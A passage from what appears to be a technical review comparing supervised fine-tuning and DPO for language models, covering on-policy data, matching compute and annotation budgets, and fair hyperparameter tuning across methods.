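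Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The SFT arm used all the prompts. The DPO arm used a tenth of them for SFT and the rest for DPO, because with Llama 7B, SFT on a tenth of the prompts had done nearly as well as SFT on all of them. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the model after its SFT stage. They tested the models on an early version of AlpacaEval, with a GPT-3 model as the baseline and the critic as the judge.

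With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding DPO with GPT-4's preferences raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models, though Llama 7B gained much less. Sharma and colleagues then used GPT-4 as the teacher. SFT on GPT-4's answers, without DPO, matched or beat the GPT-3.5 pipeline with DPO for every base model. When the DPO pipeline also used GPT-4 as the teacher, it did little or no better than SFT on all the prompts. The pattern was the same when Claude supplied both the answers and the preferences.

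These runs form a two-by-two grid of teacher and method, and the two factors interact strongly. DPO helps a great deal when the teacher is weak and hardly at all when it is strong. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from AI feedback almost entirely to using a weaker model as teacher than as critic. That is a good reason to interpret results from such pipelines carefully, but the gain with GPT-3.5 as teacher was real. A team that had GPT-3.5's answers and GPT-4's verdicts, but could not obtain GPT-4's answers, would have done better with DPO than without it. Sharma and colleagues swept the learning rate for SFT but fixed DPO's learning rate and $\beta$, so the grid may slightly understate what DPO can add after a strong teacher.

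They illustrate one explanation with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, in which the teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher expected reward than learning from preferences between pairs of the student's actions, because those pairs contained no very good actions to reinforce. In the main experiment, however, one response in every pair came from the teacher.

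Pan and colleagues found that DPO nearly reduces to SFT when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are freshly sampled, a result that fits the main experiment better. If GPT-4 as critic almost always preferred its own answer to the student's, the upgraded pipeline was close to this case, at least early in training, and DPO would have added little beyond imitation.

### Changing the author

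Upgrading the teacher changes source quality, but every pair still has one response from the teacher and one from the student. Sharma and colleagues also ran a small experiment that changed the student. They used DPO to train Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, each on preference data containing its own samples and, separately, on data containing the other model's samples, and scored the results by win rate.

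| Model trained | Llama 7B's samples | Mistral 7B's samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Both models scored 2.6 points higher with Mistral's samples than with Llama's. Mistral's samples were on-policy for Mistral and off-policy for Llama, so using a model's own samples gave no advantage on average. Mistral is the stronger model, so this looks like a small effect of source quality and no effect of whether the samples were on-policy. But each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the comparison could have missed modest effects of either kind. If the pairs were built using the study's usual method, GPT-3.5 also wrote half of the responses in both datasets, which would reduce any difference between them.

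Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They used DPO and the UltraFeedback prompts throughout, and labelled all the pairs with the same preference model. The responses came from UltraFeedback or from the model being trained, and for Zephyr-7B they also tested responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

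| Starting model | Before DPO | UltraFeedback's responses | Llama-3's responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | (its own) | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | – | 4.2 |

On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 and worse for Phi-2. For Zephyr, they were worse in the first round and better in the second, so the results don't support a general rule about on-policy data even within one study.

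Llama-3's responses help separate the two properties because they are off-policy for Zephyr but come from a single capable model. In the first round, they gave Zephyr almost the same gain as its own responses (5.4 and 5.6 points), while UltraFeedback gave 12.7, a gap that policy status can't explain. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses gave 12.5 points and Llama-3's gave 8.6. Policy status may explain this difference, but the difference disappears in the win rates without length correction (36.9 and 37.0).

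Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse responses, which UltraFeedback supplies, and later needs good ones. A wider quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses could also explain the first-round result. UltraFeedback's responses to each prompt come from several models, so the gap is probably wider than between two samples from one model. Geng and colleagues found that DPO's gains grow with that gap, up to a point.

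Experiments on forgetting also suggest that distance from the starting model matters more than who wrote the responses. Shenfeld and colleagues, who found less forgetting with on-policy methods, also trained a small image classifier to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so SFT could use many different sets of correct labels. SFT on the set closest to the starting model's own predictions retained more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. SFT on labels from a model trained by reinforcement learning forgot about as much as that model had. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the classifier experiments and 71% in the language-model experiments. Data from another author can therefore preserve old abilities as well as on-policy data can, if learning from it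 requires little change to the model.

### How policy status drifts

A fixed dataset can be on-policy at the first training step and off-policy soon afterwards, because each update changes the model but not the data. DPO causes more of this drift than chosen-only SFT. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO keeps widening the gap between the two responses in a pair until it has grown by roughly 30 units of log-probability. If the rejected response loses 20 of those units, its probability falls to about two billionths of what it was when the model wrote it. Chosen-only SFT on the same dataset raises the probability of the responses it uses, so they remain typical of what the model would write.

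Responses that are equally on-policy for both arms at the start don't stay that way, partly because the two losses change the model differently. To compare the losses, an experimenter can keep the same file in both arms, which tests each loss together with the drift it causes. To compare pipelines that would sample repeatedly in practice, the experimenter can instead draw new samples from each arm's current model, at the same intervals and with the same judge. This keeps each arm close to on-policy, but after the first refresh the arms no longer share the same data, because different models wrote it.

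*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) estimates how much accuracy SFT loses to drift. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with exact answers. One SFT arm drew 192 samples per prompt from the base model and trained on the correct ones. Another used the same number of samples in three rounds of 64, drawing the second and third rounds from the updated model. Accuracy was 66.9% with one batch and 70.1% with three, a gain of 3.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2).

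GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that drew new samples at each of 300 steps, reached 77.8% on the same prompts. Three rounds thus closed about 30% of the gap between SFT on one batch and GRPO. The remaining 7.7 points could come from more frequent sampling or from GRPO's use of wrong answers, which this experiment can't separate. Fresh data made a much larger difference in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, so the harm from drift varies by task.

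Tajwar and colleagues varied the age of the samples more directly. They drew between 64 and 256 samples at once but updated the model on 64 at a time, so with larger draws, later updates used samples from an earlier version of the model. Older samples slowed learning when the model was trained to give very short answers, but made little difference when it was trained to give answers of average length. Using each sample twice helped SFT on the best of several samples, but heavier reuse could hurt. PPO tolerated eight uses, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much, which the ordinary SFT and DPO losses do not do.

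Two studies that use the same public dataset and losses can still differ in how off-policy the data is, because that depends on the model each study starts from. The Mistral model that Tajwar and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback had already gone through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, so it probably gave GPT-3.5's responses in the dataset a higher probability than a base model without that training would.

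### Measuring the distance

A study can report a number instead of labelling its data "on-policy" or "off-policy". Tajwar and colleagues define the overlap between a dataset and a reference model as the average probability that the model gives to the dataset's responses. In practice, a study can compute the average log-probability per token under the starting model, separately for chosen and rejected responses. It can compute the same figure for the model's own samples on the same prompts as a baseline. Repeating the measurement at the end of training shows how far each arm has drifted.

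The figure needs some care, because it combines two quantities. For responses from a source $s$ and a starting model $\pi_0$,

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim s}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]=H(s)+\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the entropy $H(s)$ measures how varied the source's responses are. A source that always gives the same stock reply has zero entropy. That reply may have a higher log-probability than the model's typical samples, although the source behaves nothing like the model. A low log-probability can likewise reflect a varied source and not a distant one. If the source is an open model, there is a simple fix. Averaging $\log s(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)$ over its responses gives the KL divergence directly.

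The best of 32 samples from $\pi_0$ can be much better than a typical one and still be nearly on-policy. Keeping the best of $n$ samples gives a distribution whose KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is $\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ if there are no ties, or about 2.5 nats for 32 samples. By comparison, a different model whose divergence from $\pi_0$ is only 0.1 nats per token is 30 nats away over a 300-token response.

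Sun and colleagues offer a rule for choosing between two datasets. For each prompt, a preference model compares responses from the model being trained with those in the off-policy dataset, and whichever set wins more often should be better for training. (The formula in the paper's table caption reverses the two counts.) In their DPO experiments, the rule picked the better dataset for 14 of 15 starting checkpoints across five models, though some of the differences were tiny. Because the rule uses only the relative quality of the responses, not their probability under the model, its success suggests that quality mattered more than whether the model itself wrote the responses.

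A dataset can also be made more on-policy without changing the loss. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) uses a sampling procedure to bring off-policy data closer to the model's own output before ordinary SFT. Running DPO on chosen responses treated the same way would show whether the two losses benefit equally.

### The same self-generated data for both methods

The most direct way to match the two methods' policy status at the start is to train both on the starting model's own samples. Pang and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that SFT scored higher on two mathematics benchmarks, while DPO scored higher on science questions. In a more recent chemistry experiment by Aneesh and colleagues, SFT on the model's own correct answers raised accuracy from 31.0% to 38.9%, and a further DPO stage raised it to 42.8%, a total gain of 11.8 points. DPO applied directly to the starting checkpoint achieved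 about half that gain, which puts it at around 37%, slightly below SFT alone.

The two arms used slightly different data. SFT used eight samples per reaction and kept the correct ones, which gave 47,492 examples. DPO used 16 samples per reaction and kept one pair for each reaction that had both a correct and an incorrect answer. DPO also included a small SFT term. Given these differences and a gap of about 2 points, the result is close to a tie.

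SFT followed by DPO reached 42.8%, but the DPO pairs came from the improved checkpoint, so the second stage had fresh data as well as a new loss. The result is therefore not evidence that the DPO loss is better for a second stage. Another round of SFT on correct samples from the same checkpoint would show how much the fresh data help without the new loss.

Matching on self-generated data also depends on the model still having something to learn from its samples. Aneesh and colleagues repeated the pipeline with a 27-billion-parameter model. After learning from the teacher, the model was already right in 85.8% of its samples on the training reactions, and training on its own answers added little.

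*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, the code-completion study in which DPO collapsed, used off-policy rejected responses taken from frontier models. The paper argues that careful selection of the examples had already given SFT most of the information in the preferences. The off-policy responses may also have contributed to the collapse, since making another model's mistakes less likely doesn't necessarily correct the trained model's own. Replacing the rejected completions with the trained model's own errors would test this.

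A fuller design would extend the swap between Llama and Mistral to two models of similar strength. Each model would train on its own samples and on the other's, with both SFT and DPO, for eight runs in total. Swapping the samples would change whether they are on-policy while keeping their quality roughly the same, and comparing the SFT and DPO runs would show whether being on-policy matters more for one loss than for the other.

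## Matching examples, tokens, compute and annotation cost

An SFT arm and a DPO arm can start from the same checkpoint and use the same preference pairs but still get different amounts of training. Papers often say that both methods had "the same budget", which can mean the same number of prompts, responses, trained tokens or optimiser steps (updates to the weights), the same amount of computation, or the same annotation cost. DPO uses two responses per prompt and SFT uses one, so matching the arms on one of these measures usually makes them differ on another.

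### One dataset, five budgets

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts, each with a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 250. The model has 8 billion parameters, and training lasts one epoch. Excluding prompt tokens, SFT trains on 3.0 million tokens and DPO on 5.5 million.

*sGPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, sets out the usual way to turn tokens into compute. A forward pass, which computes the probabilities, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about 4 more. Each trained token therefore costs 6 operations per parameter, and DPO adds 2 for the reference model's forward pass:

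$$C_{\text{SFT}}=6\times 8\times10^{9}\times 3.0\times10^{6}=1.44\times10^{17},\qquad C_{\text{DPO}}=(6+2)\times 8\times10^{9}\times 5.5\times10^{6}=3.52\times10^{17}.$$

DPO uses about 2.4 times as much compute as SFT. The rejected responses account for a factor of 1.83 and the reference model for a factor of 1.33. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* reports that DPO takes two to three times the GPU time of SFT in real runs, which agrees fairly well with this estimate. If the software processes the prompt once with each response, long prompts raise the ratio a little, and a 1,000-token prompt would raise it to 2.6.

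The reference model never changes, so its probabilities can be cached. Hugging Face's documentation describes an option that computes them once and then discards the reference model, and EasyDeL, another training library, has the same option. In a single epoch this saves memory but no compute, because every response needs one reference pass either way. The saving comes from later epochs. With caching, DPO's compute over $n$ epochs, relative to SFT's, is

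$$\frac{5.5\,(6n+2)}{3.0\times 6n},$$

which is 2.44 for one epoch, 2.14 for two and 2.04 for three, and approaches 1.83. Several runs that vary only $\beta$ or the learning rate can also share one set of cached values.

The other way to close the gap is to give SFT more training. The table assumes a batch of 16 prompts per step.

| Arm | Distinct responses | Trained tokens | Steps | Operations |
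|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 20,000 | 5.5 million | 625 | 3.52 × 10¹⁷ |
| SFT, one epoch | 10,000 | 3.0 million | 625 | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ |
| SFT, 1.83 epochs | 10,000 | 5.5 million | 1,146 | 2.64 × 10¹⁷ |
| SFT, 2.44 epochs | 10,000 | 7.3 million | 1,528 | 3.52 × 10¹⁷ |
| SFT, one epoch with 14,444 fresh chosen responses | 24,444 | 7.3 million | 1,528 | 3.52 × 10¹⁷ |

None of the SFT arms matches DPO in every column. The right one depends on what the experimenter wants to know.

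| Question | What to match | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| What changes if only the loss changes? | Prompts, chosen responses and epochs | Tokens and compute |
| Does DPO lead only because it trains on more text? | Trained tokens | Steps and repetition |
| Did one arm simply make more updates? | Optimiser steps | Tokens per step |
| Which loss makes better use of a fixed amount of hardware time? | Compute | Steps, and either repetition or data |
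| Which pipeline gives the better model for the money? | Annotation cost plus compute | Almost everything else |

Equal token counts are a weaker control than they seem. Nearly half of DPO's tokens in this example come from responses that the model isn't meant to imitate. A pair that the model already ranks well also takes as much compute to process as any other, but barely changes the model.

Optimiser steps are easy to leave unmatched. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to be more or less repetitive and, separately, more or less sycophantic, and took its main results from the last checkpoint of each run. The DPO runs all ended at step 60, while the SFT runs ended at steps 100 and 600 for repetition and at 120 and 360 for sycophancy. A difference between the final SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from the number of updates as well as from the loss. The OPT-350M study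 also used two epochs of SFT but only one of DPO.

### When SFT gets extra epochs

Training the SFT arm for a second pass over the same responses equalises compute without adding data. Too many passes cause overfitting, in which the model memorises its training responses and gets worse on new prompts. Matching compute this way can then favour DPO because the SFT model has overfitted.

How soon extra epochs start to do harm varies a great deal. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks, for one, two, four or eight epochs. The loss on held-out responses reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, but the judged quality of the answers held steady or improved through eight epochs. General instruction following got worse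 in about half of the settings, and on one customer-support task the IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. The quality scores are weak evidence that the extra epochs did no harm, because the training responses had been refined until they passed the same judge.

*PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish models, describes serious overfitting in the fourth and fifth epochs of SFT. The developers then limited training to two or three epochs. By contrast, models in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) could be trained on up to 64 repetitions of the fine-tuning data before they overfitted.

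Repeating examples can even work better than adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) held the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples, which were long worked solutions. Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on three reasoning benchmarks after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish answers within the length limit, because an unfinished answer scores nothing. The single-epoch models finished only 24% of their answers, compared with 89% for the 32-epoch models. The benefit of repetition has a limit, since Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs, with 29%, and fell to 12% at 128.

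These results conflict less than they appear to, because O'Neill and colleagues found early overfitting in the loss, and Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise while accuracy improved. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide to when extra epochs stop helping, and an experimenter who stops SFT at the lowest validation loss may stop too soon.

In the worked example, matching compute takes only 2.4 epochs of SFT, which is probably safe for most data. If DPO ran for three epochs without caching, the match would take 7.3 epochs, well into the range where some of these models deteriorated. A better rule is to treat DPO's compute as an upper limit for SFT rather than a required amount. The experimenter trains separate SFT runs of, say, one, two, four and seven epochs, each with its own learning-rate schedule, and picks the one with the best task score on held-out prompts. If SFT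 scores highest at two epochs and still scores below DPO, a shortage of compute does not explain the gap.

Using new chosen responses avoids the repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with half as many passes over 10,000, keeping the total number of examples processed the same, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. But an SFT arm with 14,444 extra responses no longer has the same data as the DPO arm, so the comparison is a fair test of the two pipelines but doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

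### Splitting a fixed number of examples

*Balancing the Budget* is the largest study of budgets for the two methods. Raghavendra and colleagues asked how to divide annotation between SFT data and preference data when preference training follows SFT. They did over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, counting each demonstration or preference pair as one example. For each budget, they tried giving SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples and using the rest for preference training. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the main preference method was DPO.

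Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With larger budgets, performance generally improved as the share of preference data grew, so long as some SFT remained. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. The gain was smaller in mathematics, where the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. KTO, the other preference method tested, produced a similar pattern.

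The threshold of 1,000 is approximate. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, which follows up this study, found that the ranking of the splits fluctuates at budgets below 5,000. Undertraining of DPO may also explain part of SFT's early lead, because Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO at a tenth of SFT's learning rate, and 1,000 examples give only about 125 steps at their settings.

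Running DPO directly on the base model, with no SFT, worked badly. They call this the cold-start problem. Smaller models gained little or nothing on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but made only modest progress in mathematics. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised GSM8K performance by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as the SFT share grew.

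Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the format of the answers. The training solutions had numbered steps, whereas the base model often replied with a bare number. They read 50 test answers from each of several models and found that DPO from the base model encouraged some step-by-step reasoning but didn't teach the required format. The answers after DPO alone averaged 568 characters, against 457 in the training data, and some of them rambled. With 1,000 SFT examples followed by 9,000 preference pairs, the average was 446 and the answers followed the format. Lowering $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the base model, helped DPO slightly in mathematics, which is consistent with their explanation.

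The source of the pairs may also matter. The responses in the mathematics pairs came from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint that had been through SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples. When 10% of a 10,000-example budget goes to SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model starts DPO as almost the same model that generated the pairs. The pairs are therefore close to on-policy for that model but off-policy for the base model. The small SFT stage changes both the format of the answers and how well the data fit the model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Running DPO from the base model on pairs it generated itself would help, provided that it produced enough correct answers to choose from.

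### What the design holds fixed

Every split in *Balancing the Budget* has the same number of examples, and both stages use two epochs and the same batch size, so the total number of optimiser steps is almost the same for every split. Within each task, either people produced the data for both stages or models did. The design doesn't match responses, tokens or compute, all of which rise with the share of preference examples.

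More importantly, the SFT and DPO stages used different data. Raghavendra and colleagues never reused a prompt across stages, because reuse had hurt performance in early experiments. In mathematics, the SFT prompts came from the GSM8K training set, which closely resembles the test set, and GPT-4o generated the solutions. The preference prompts came from a Tülu 3 dataset, and the Llama checkpoint generated the responses. Comparing all-SFT with all-DPO therefore changes the prompts and the model that generated the responses, as well as the loss.

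Helpfulness comes closest to a matched comparison. Both stages drew prompts from one shuffled pool, and the SFT response and the chosen response were each the highest-rated one available. Even there, no arm ran SFT on the chosen responses from the preference pairs, so the study is weak evidence about which loss is better, though it is good evidence about how to allocate annotation.

How much the split matters also depends on the kind of budget. The follow-up study counts a split as near-optimal if its score is within a set percentage of the best. With at least 5,000 examples and a 10% tolerance, near-optimal splits covered 55–75% of the range of possible splits on most tasks. A 10% tolerance is loose, since 10% of a score of 60 is 6 points, which is larger than several of the gaps between SFT and DPO in the matched experiments above. With a 5% tolerance, an even split was near-optimal in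 only 20% of cases for Llama on helpfulness.

When the same researchers fixed GPU time instead of the number of examples, counting each DPO example as twice the GPU time of an SFT example, the range of near-optimal splits shrank sharply. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, only one split was near-optimal even at the 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, near-optimal splits covered a quarter of the full range.

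### Prices for demonstrations and preferences

If we match only the number of examples, we treat a demonstration and a preference pair as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues calculated the cost of their synthetic mathematics data at GPT-4o's early 2025 prices as $0.0023 per SFT example and $0.0011 per preference label. At those prices, $23 would buy 10,000 demonstrations or about 20,900 preference labels. With the response lengths in the worked example, one epoch of DPO on that many pairs would take about five times the compute of SFT on the demonstrations, so matching annotation cost can widen the gap in compute.

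They then recalculated their results for demonstrations priced from one-fifth to ten times as much as a preference label. Doing some SFT first and then spending most of the money on preferences worked better at most of these prices. SFT did better when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

Other projects report very different prices. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-annotation effort, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per annotated pair. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues assume $1.30 for a human-annotated pair and calculate $0.01 to $0.02 for a synthetic one.

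Judging that synthetic data cost more than writing it, contrary to the usual assumption. For the helpfulness data, generating all the conversations, including both candidate responses, cost about $16. Judging them cost $1,053, because a larger model voted 32 times on each pair. Unjudged responses for SFT would have cost very little by comparison, but chosen-only SFT would have cost as much as DPO because it needs the same judgements.

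Banerjee and colleagues matched human and synthetic data by cost and ran SFT and then DPO on each, taking the SFT data from the chosen responses of the same pairs. They compared data sources rather than losses, but their smallest budget shows that matching by cost can produce very different numbers of training updates. One hundred dollars bought 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. At their batch size of 16 and two epochs, that comes to about 10 steps per stage for the human data and over 1,200 for the synthetic data. Models trained on the 76 human pairs stayed close to the untrained baseline, which may be partly due to the small number of updates. Extra epochs on the human data could have tested this at almost no additional annotation cost.

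Both studies leave training compute out of the budget because it costs little compared with annotation. That is clearly justified for human annotation, but less so for synthetic data. Raghavendra and colleagues put the cost of fine-tuning at $0.00001 per example, but their own figures of $1.75 an hour and 10,000 examples an hour give nearly $0.0002, about a sixth of the price of a synthetic preference label. The follow-up study estimates that DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model costs $0.0003 per example. At that rate, four training runs cost more than the labels, so a team that tries several learning rates and values of $\beta$ can spend more on those runs than on the data.

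## Tuning hyperparameters equally for each method

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and $\beta$, are settings that the experimenter chooses before training. A method's search budget is the number of settings the experimenter tries before reporting its best result, and it influences which method wins. If DPO gets 24 tries and SFT gets one, a gap between their scores reflects the extra tuning as well as the difference in loss function.

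### Why the same learning rate isn't equal treatment

The same learning rate has different effects under the SFT and DPO losses, so sharing one, as Li's comparison of 51 algorithms did, does not ensure a fair comparison. At the first step of DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's gradient is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ times its size under SFT, because DPO multiplies it by $\beta$ and by the initial pair weight of 0.5. With plain gradient descent, DPO would need a learning rate 20 times higher than SFT's for this gradient to change the weights by the same amount.

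In practice, DPO usually gets a lower learning rate than SFT. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so a constant factor in the gradient, such as 0.05, mostly cancels out. The updates still differ in direction, because whatever the chosen and rejected responses have in common partly cancels in the DPO gradient. An update of normal size therefore goes mainly into separating them. SFT also approaches a fixed target, while DPO can keep widening the gap between the two responses. Both properties plausibly make it easier to overshoot with DPO.

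Three studies show how much the rates vary. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced a DPO variant that drops the reference model, averages log-probabilities over tokens and requires a minimum gap $\gamma$ between the responses. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposed running DPO twice from the same checkpoint, using the first run's model as the reference for the second. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight preference losses. All three studies trained base models with SFT on UltraChat, a large set of synthetic conversations, and then with preference methods on UltraFeedback.

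| Study | SFT learning rate | SFT epochs | DPO learning rate | SFT rate ÷ DPO rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SimPO* | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ (range searched) | 20 to 67 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ (best values) | 6 to 20 |
| *Pre-DPO* | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ (best values) | 2 to 2.5 |

Raghavendra and colleagues used a factor of ten, which is somewhere in the middle. But none of the three studies reports a search over SFT's learning rate, and the fixed rates they chose differ by a factor of ten.

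### Four ways to choose the settings

| Rule | What it equalises | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Same values for both methods | The numbers in the configuration file | Favours the loss that those values happen to suit |
| Published defaults | Reliance on earlier work | Favours the method whose defaults come from a similar model and dataset |
| Equal number of trials | Search budget | Favours the method with fewer hyperparameters or a better-placed range |
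| Search until the score stops improving | How close each method gets to its best | Favours the method with more trials, if the paper reports the score used for selection |

Default hyperparameters can be far from the best values. Rafailov and colleagues' default for $\beta$ is 0.1, but Gorbatovski and colleagues got the best AlpacaEval 2 score from an 8-billion-parameter model by setting it to 0.003. Search ranges can also become defaults. *SimPER* (2025), which proposes another preference loss, reuses the general settings and search strategy of *SimPO*, including the fixed SFT learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. This makes results easier to compare between papers, but any flaw in the original ranges carries over.

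Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee that the searches cover equally wide ranges. Four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶ span little more than a factor of three. If the best setting lies at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, and the experimenter should extend the search in that direction.

How much to tune each method depends on the question. A practitioner who can only do five runs wants to know which method does better after five runs. A claim about what each loss can achieve requires tuning both methods until more trials stop helping.

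### How an extra hyperparameter raises the best score

DPO has a hyperparameter, $\beta$, that SFT lacks. An experimenter who tries four learning rates for each method, and six values of $\beta$ at each learning rate for DPO, will run SFT 4 times and DPO 24 times. Even if the two methods are equally good on average, the best of 24 scores will tend to beat the best of 4.

Suppose that a method's scores scatter normally around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$, independently for each setting. The expected best of $n$ scores is

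$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. With $s=2$ points, this gives:

| Settings tried | Expected best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 3.9 |
| 48 | 4.5 |

DPO would therefore appear to lead by almost 2 points. In a real grid, this apparent lead is usually somewhat smaller, because neighbouring settings give similar scores and 24 of them are equivalent to fewer than 24 independent tries.

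What happens to this lead on new data depends on why the scores scatter. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance due to real differences between settings and $\varepsilon^2$ the variance due to chance, such as the random seed and the choice of test questions. The part of the winner's expected margin that survives a fresh run on fresh questions is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

If chance accounts for half of the variance, the best of 24 keeps about 1.9 of its 3.9 points, the best of 4 keeps about 1 of its 2.1, and DPO's lead shrinks to about 0.9. If chance accounts for all of the variance, the lead disappears. Chance alone can produce this much variation, since Li measured a standard deviation of about 2 points between two seeds of the same DPO run.

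The remaining 0.9 points are a real difference between the two chosen models, but they are not evidence about the loss, because SFT would have matched DPO with 24 runs. A search of that size is easy to build, for example by combining six learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ with four numbers of epochs. Matching the compute used for searching would give SFT even more runs. In the earlier worked example, one epoch of DPO used 2.44 times as much compute as one of SFT, so 24 one-epoch DPO runs would use as much as about 59 one-epoch SFT runs.

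### Selecting settings and checkpoints on separate data

The usual safeguard is to divide the evaluation data in two. The experimenter picks the settings by their scores on a validation set, then scores only the model with the chosen settings on a test set. Retraining with those settings and new seeds also removes the effect of a lucky seed in the original run.

Many preference studies don't keep separate instructions for tuning and reporting because AlpacaEval 2 is a single set of 805 instructions. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, chose settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores and then reported those same scores. Splitting the instructions at random, with half for choosing settings and half for reporting results, would avoid this problem but would make the error bars larger.

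Choosing the best checkpoint is also a form of search, as is keeping the best of several seeds. A run that saves ten checkpoints has ten chances at a lucky score, though the benefit is smaller than that of ten separate runs because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. Both arms should save the same number of checkpoints, at the same fractions of training, and use the same task score to choose among them, because the two training losses aren't comparable and validation loss is a poor guide even for SFT.

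Test-time settings can also favour one method. For one of their models, Meng and colleagues tried five sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model's word choice more random) with the DPO model, then used the best one for every method, including the SFT baseline.

### Retuned baselines in 2024 and 2025

Meng and colleagues warned in 2024 that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because of too little tuning. They tuned the learning rate separately for each preference method and found that the best value varied between methods. With this tuning, many DPO variants did no better than standard DPO.

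SimPO, the paper's own method, still had more settings to try than DPO. If the search covered every combination of the listed values, DPO had 12 settings (three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates) and SimPO had 48 (two values of $\beta$, six of $\gamma$ and four learning rates). On Llama-3-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 6.2 for SFT, 18.2 for DPO and 22.0 for SimPO. If scores across settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, going from 12 to 48 tries raises the expected best score by about 1.2 points, which would explain only part of SimPO's 3.8-point lead over DPO.

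The range of $\beta$ may also have contributed to the gap. The lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried for DPO was 0.01. When Gorbatovski and colleagues extended the range down to 0.001, using a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, DPO scored 26.8 and SimPO 27.7. The two studies differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the narrow range caused the earlier gap, but it shows that the two losses don't always produce that gap.

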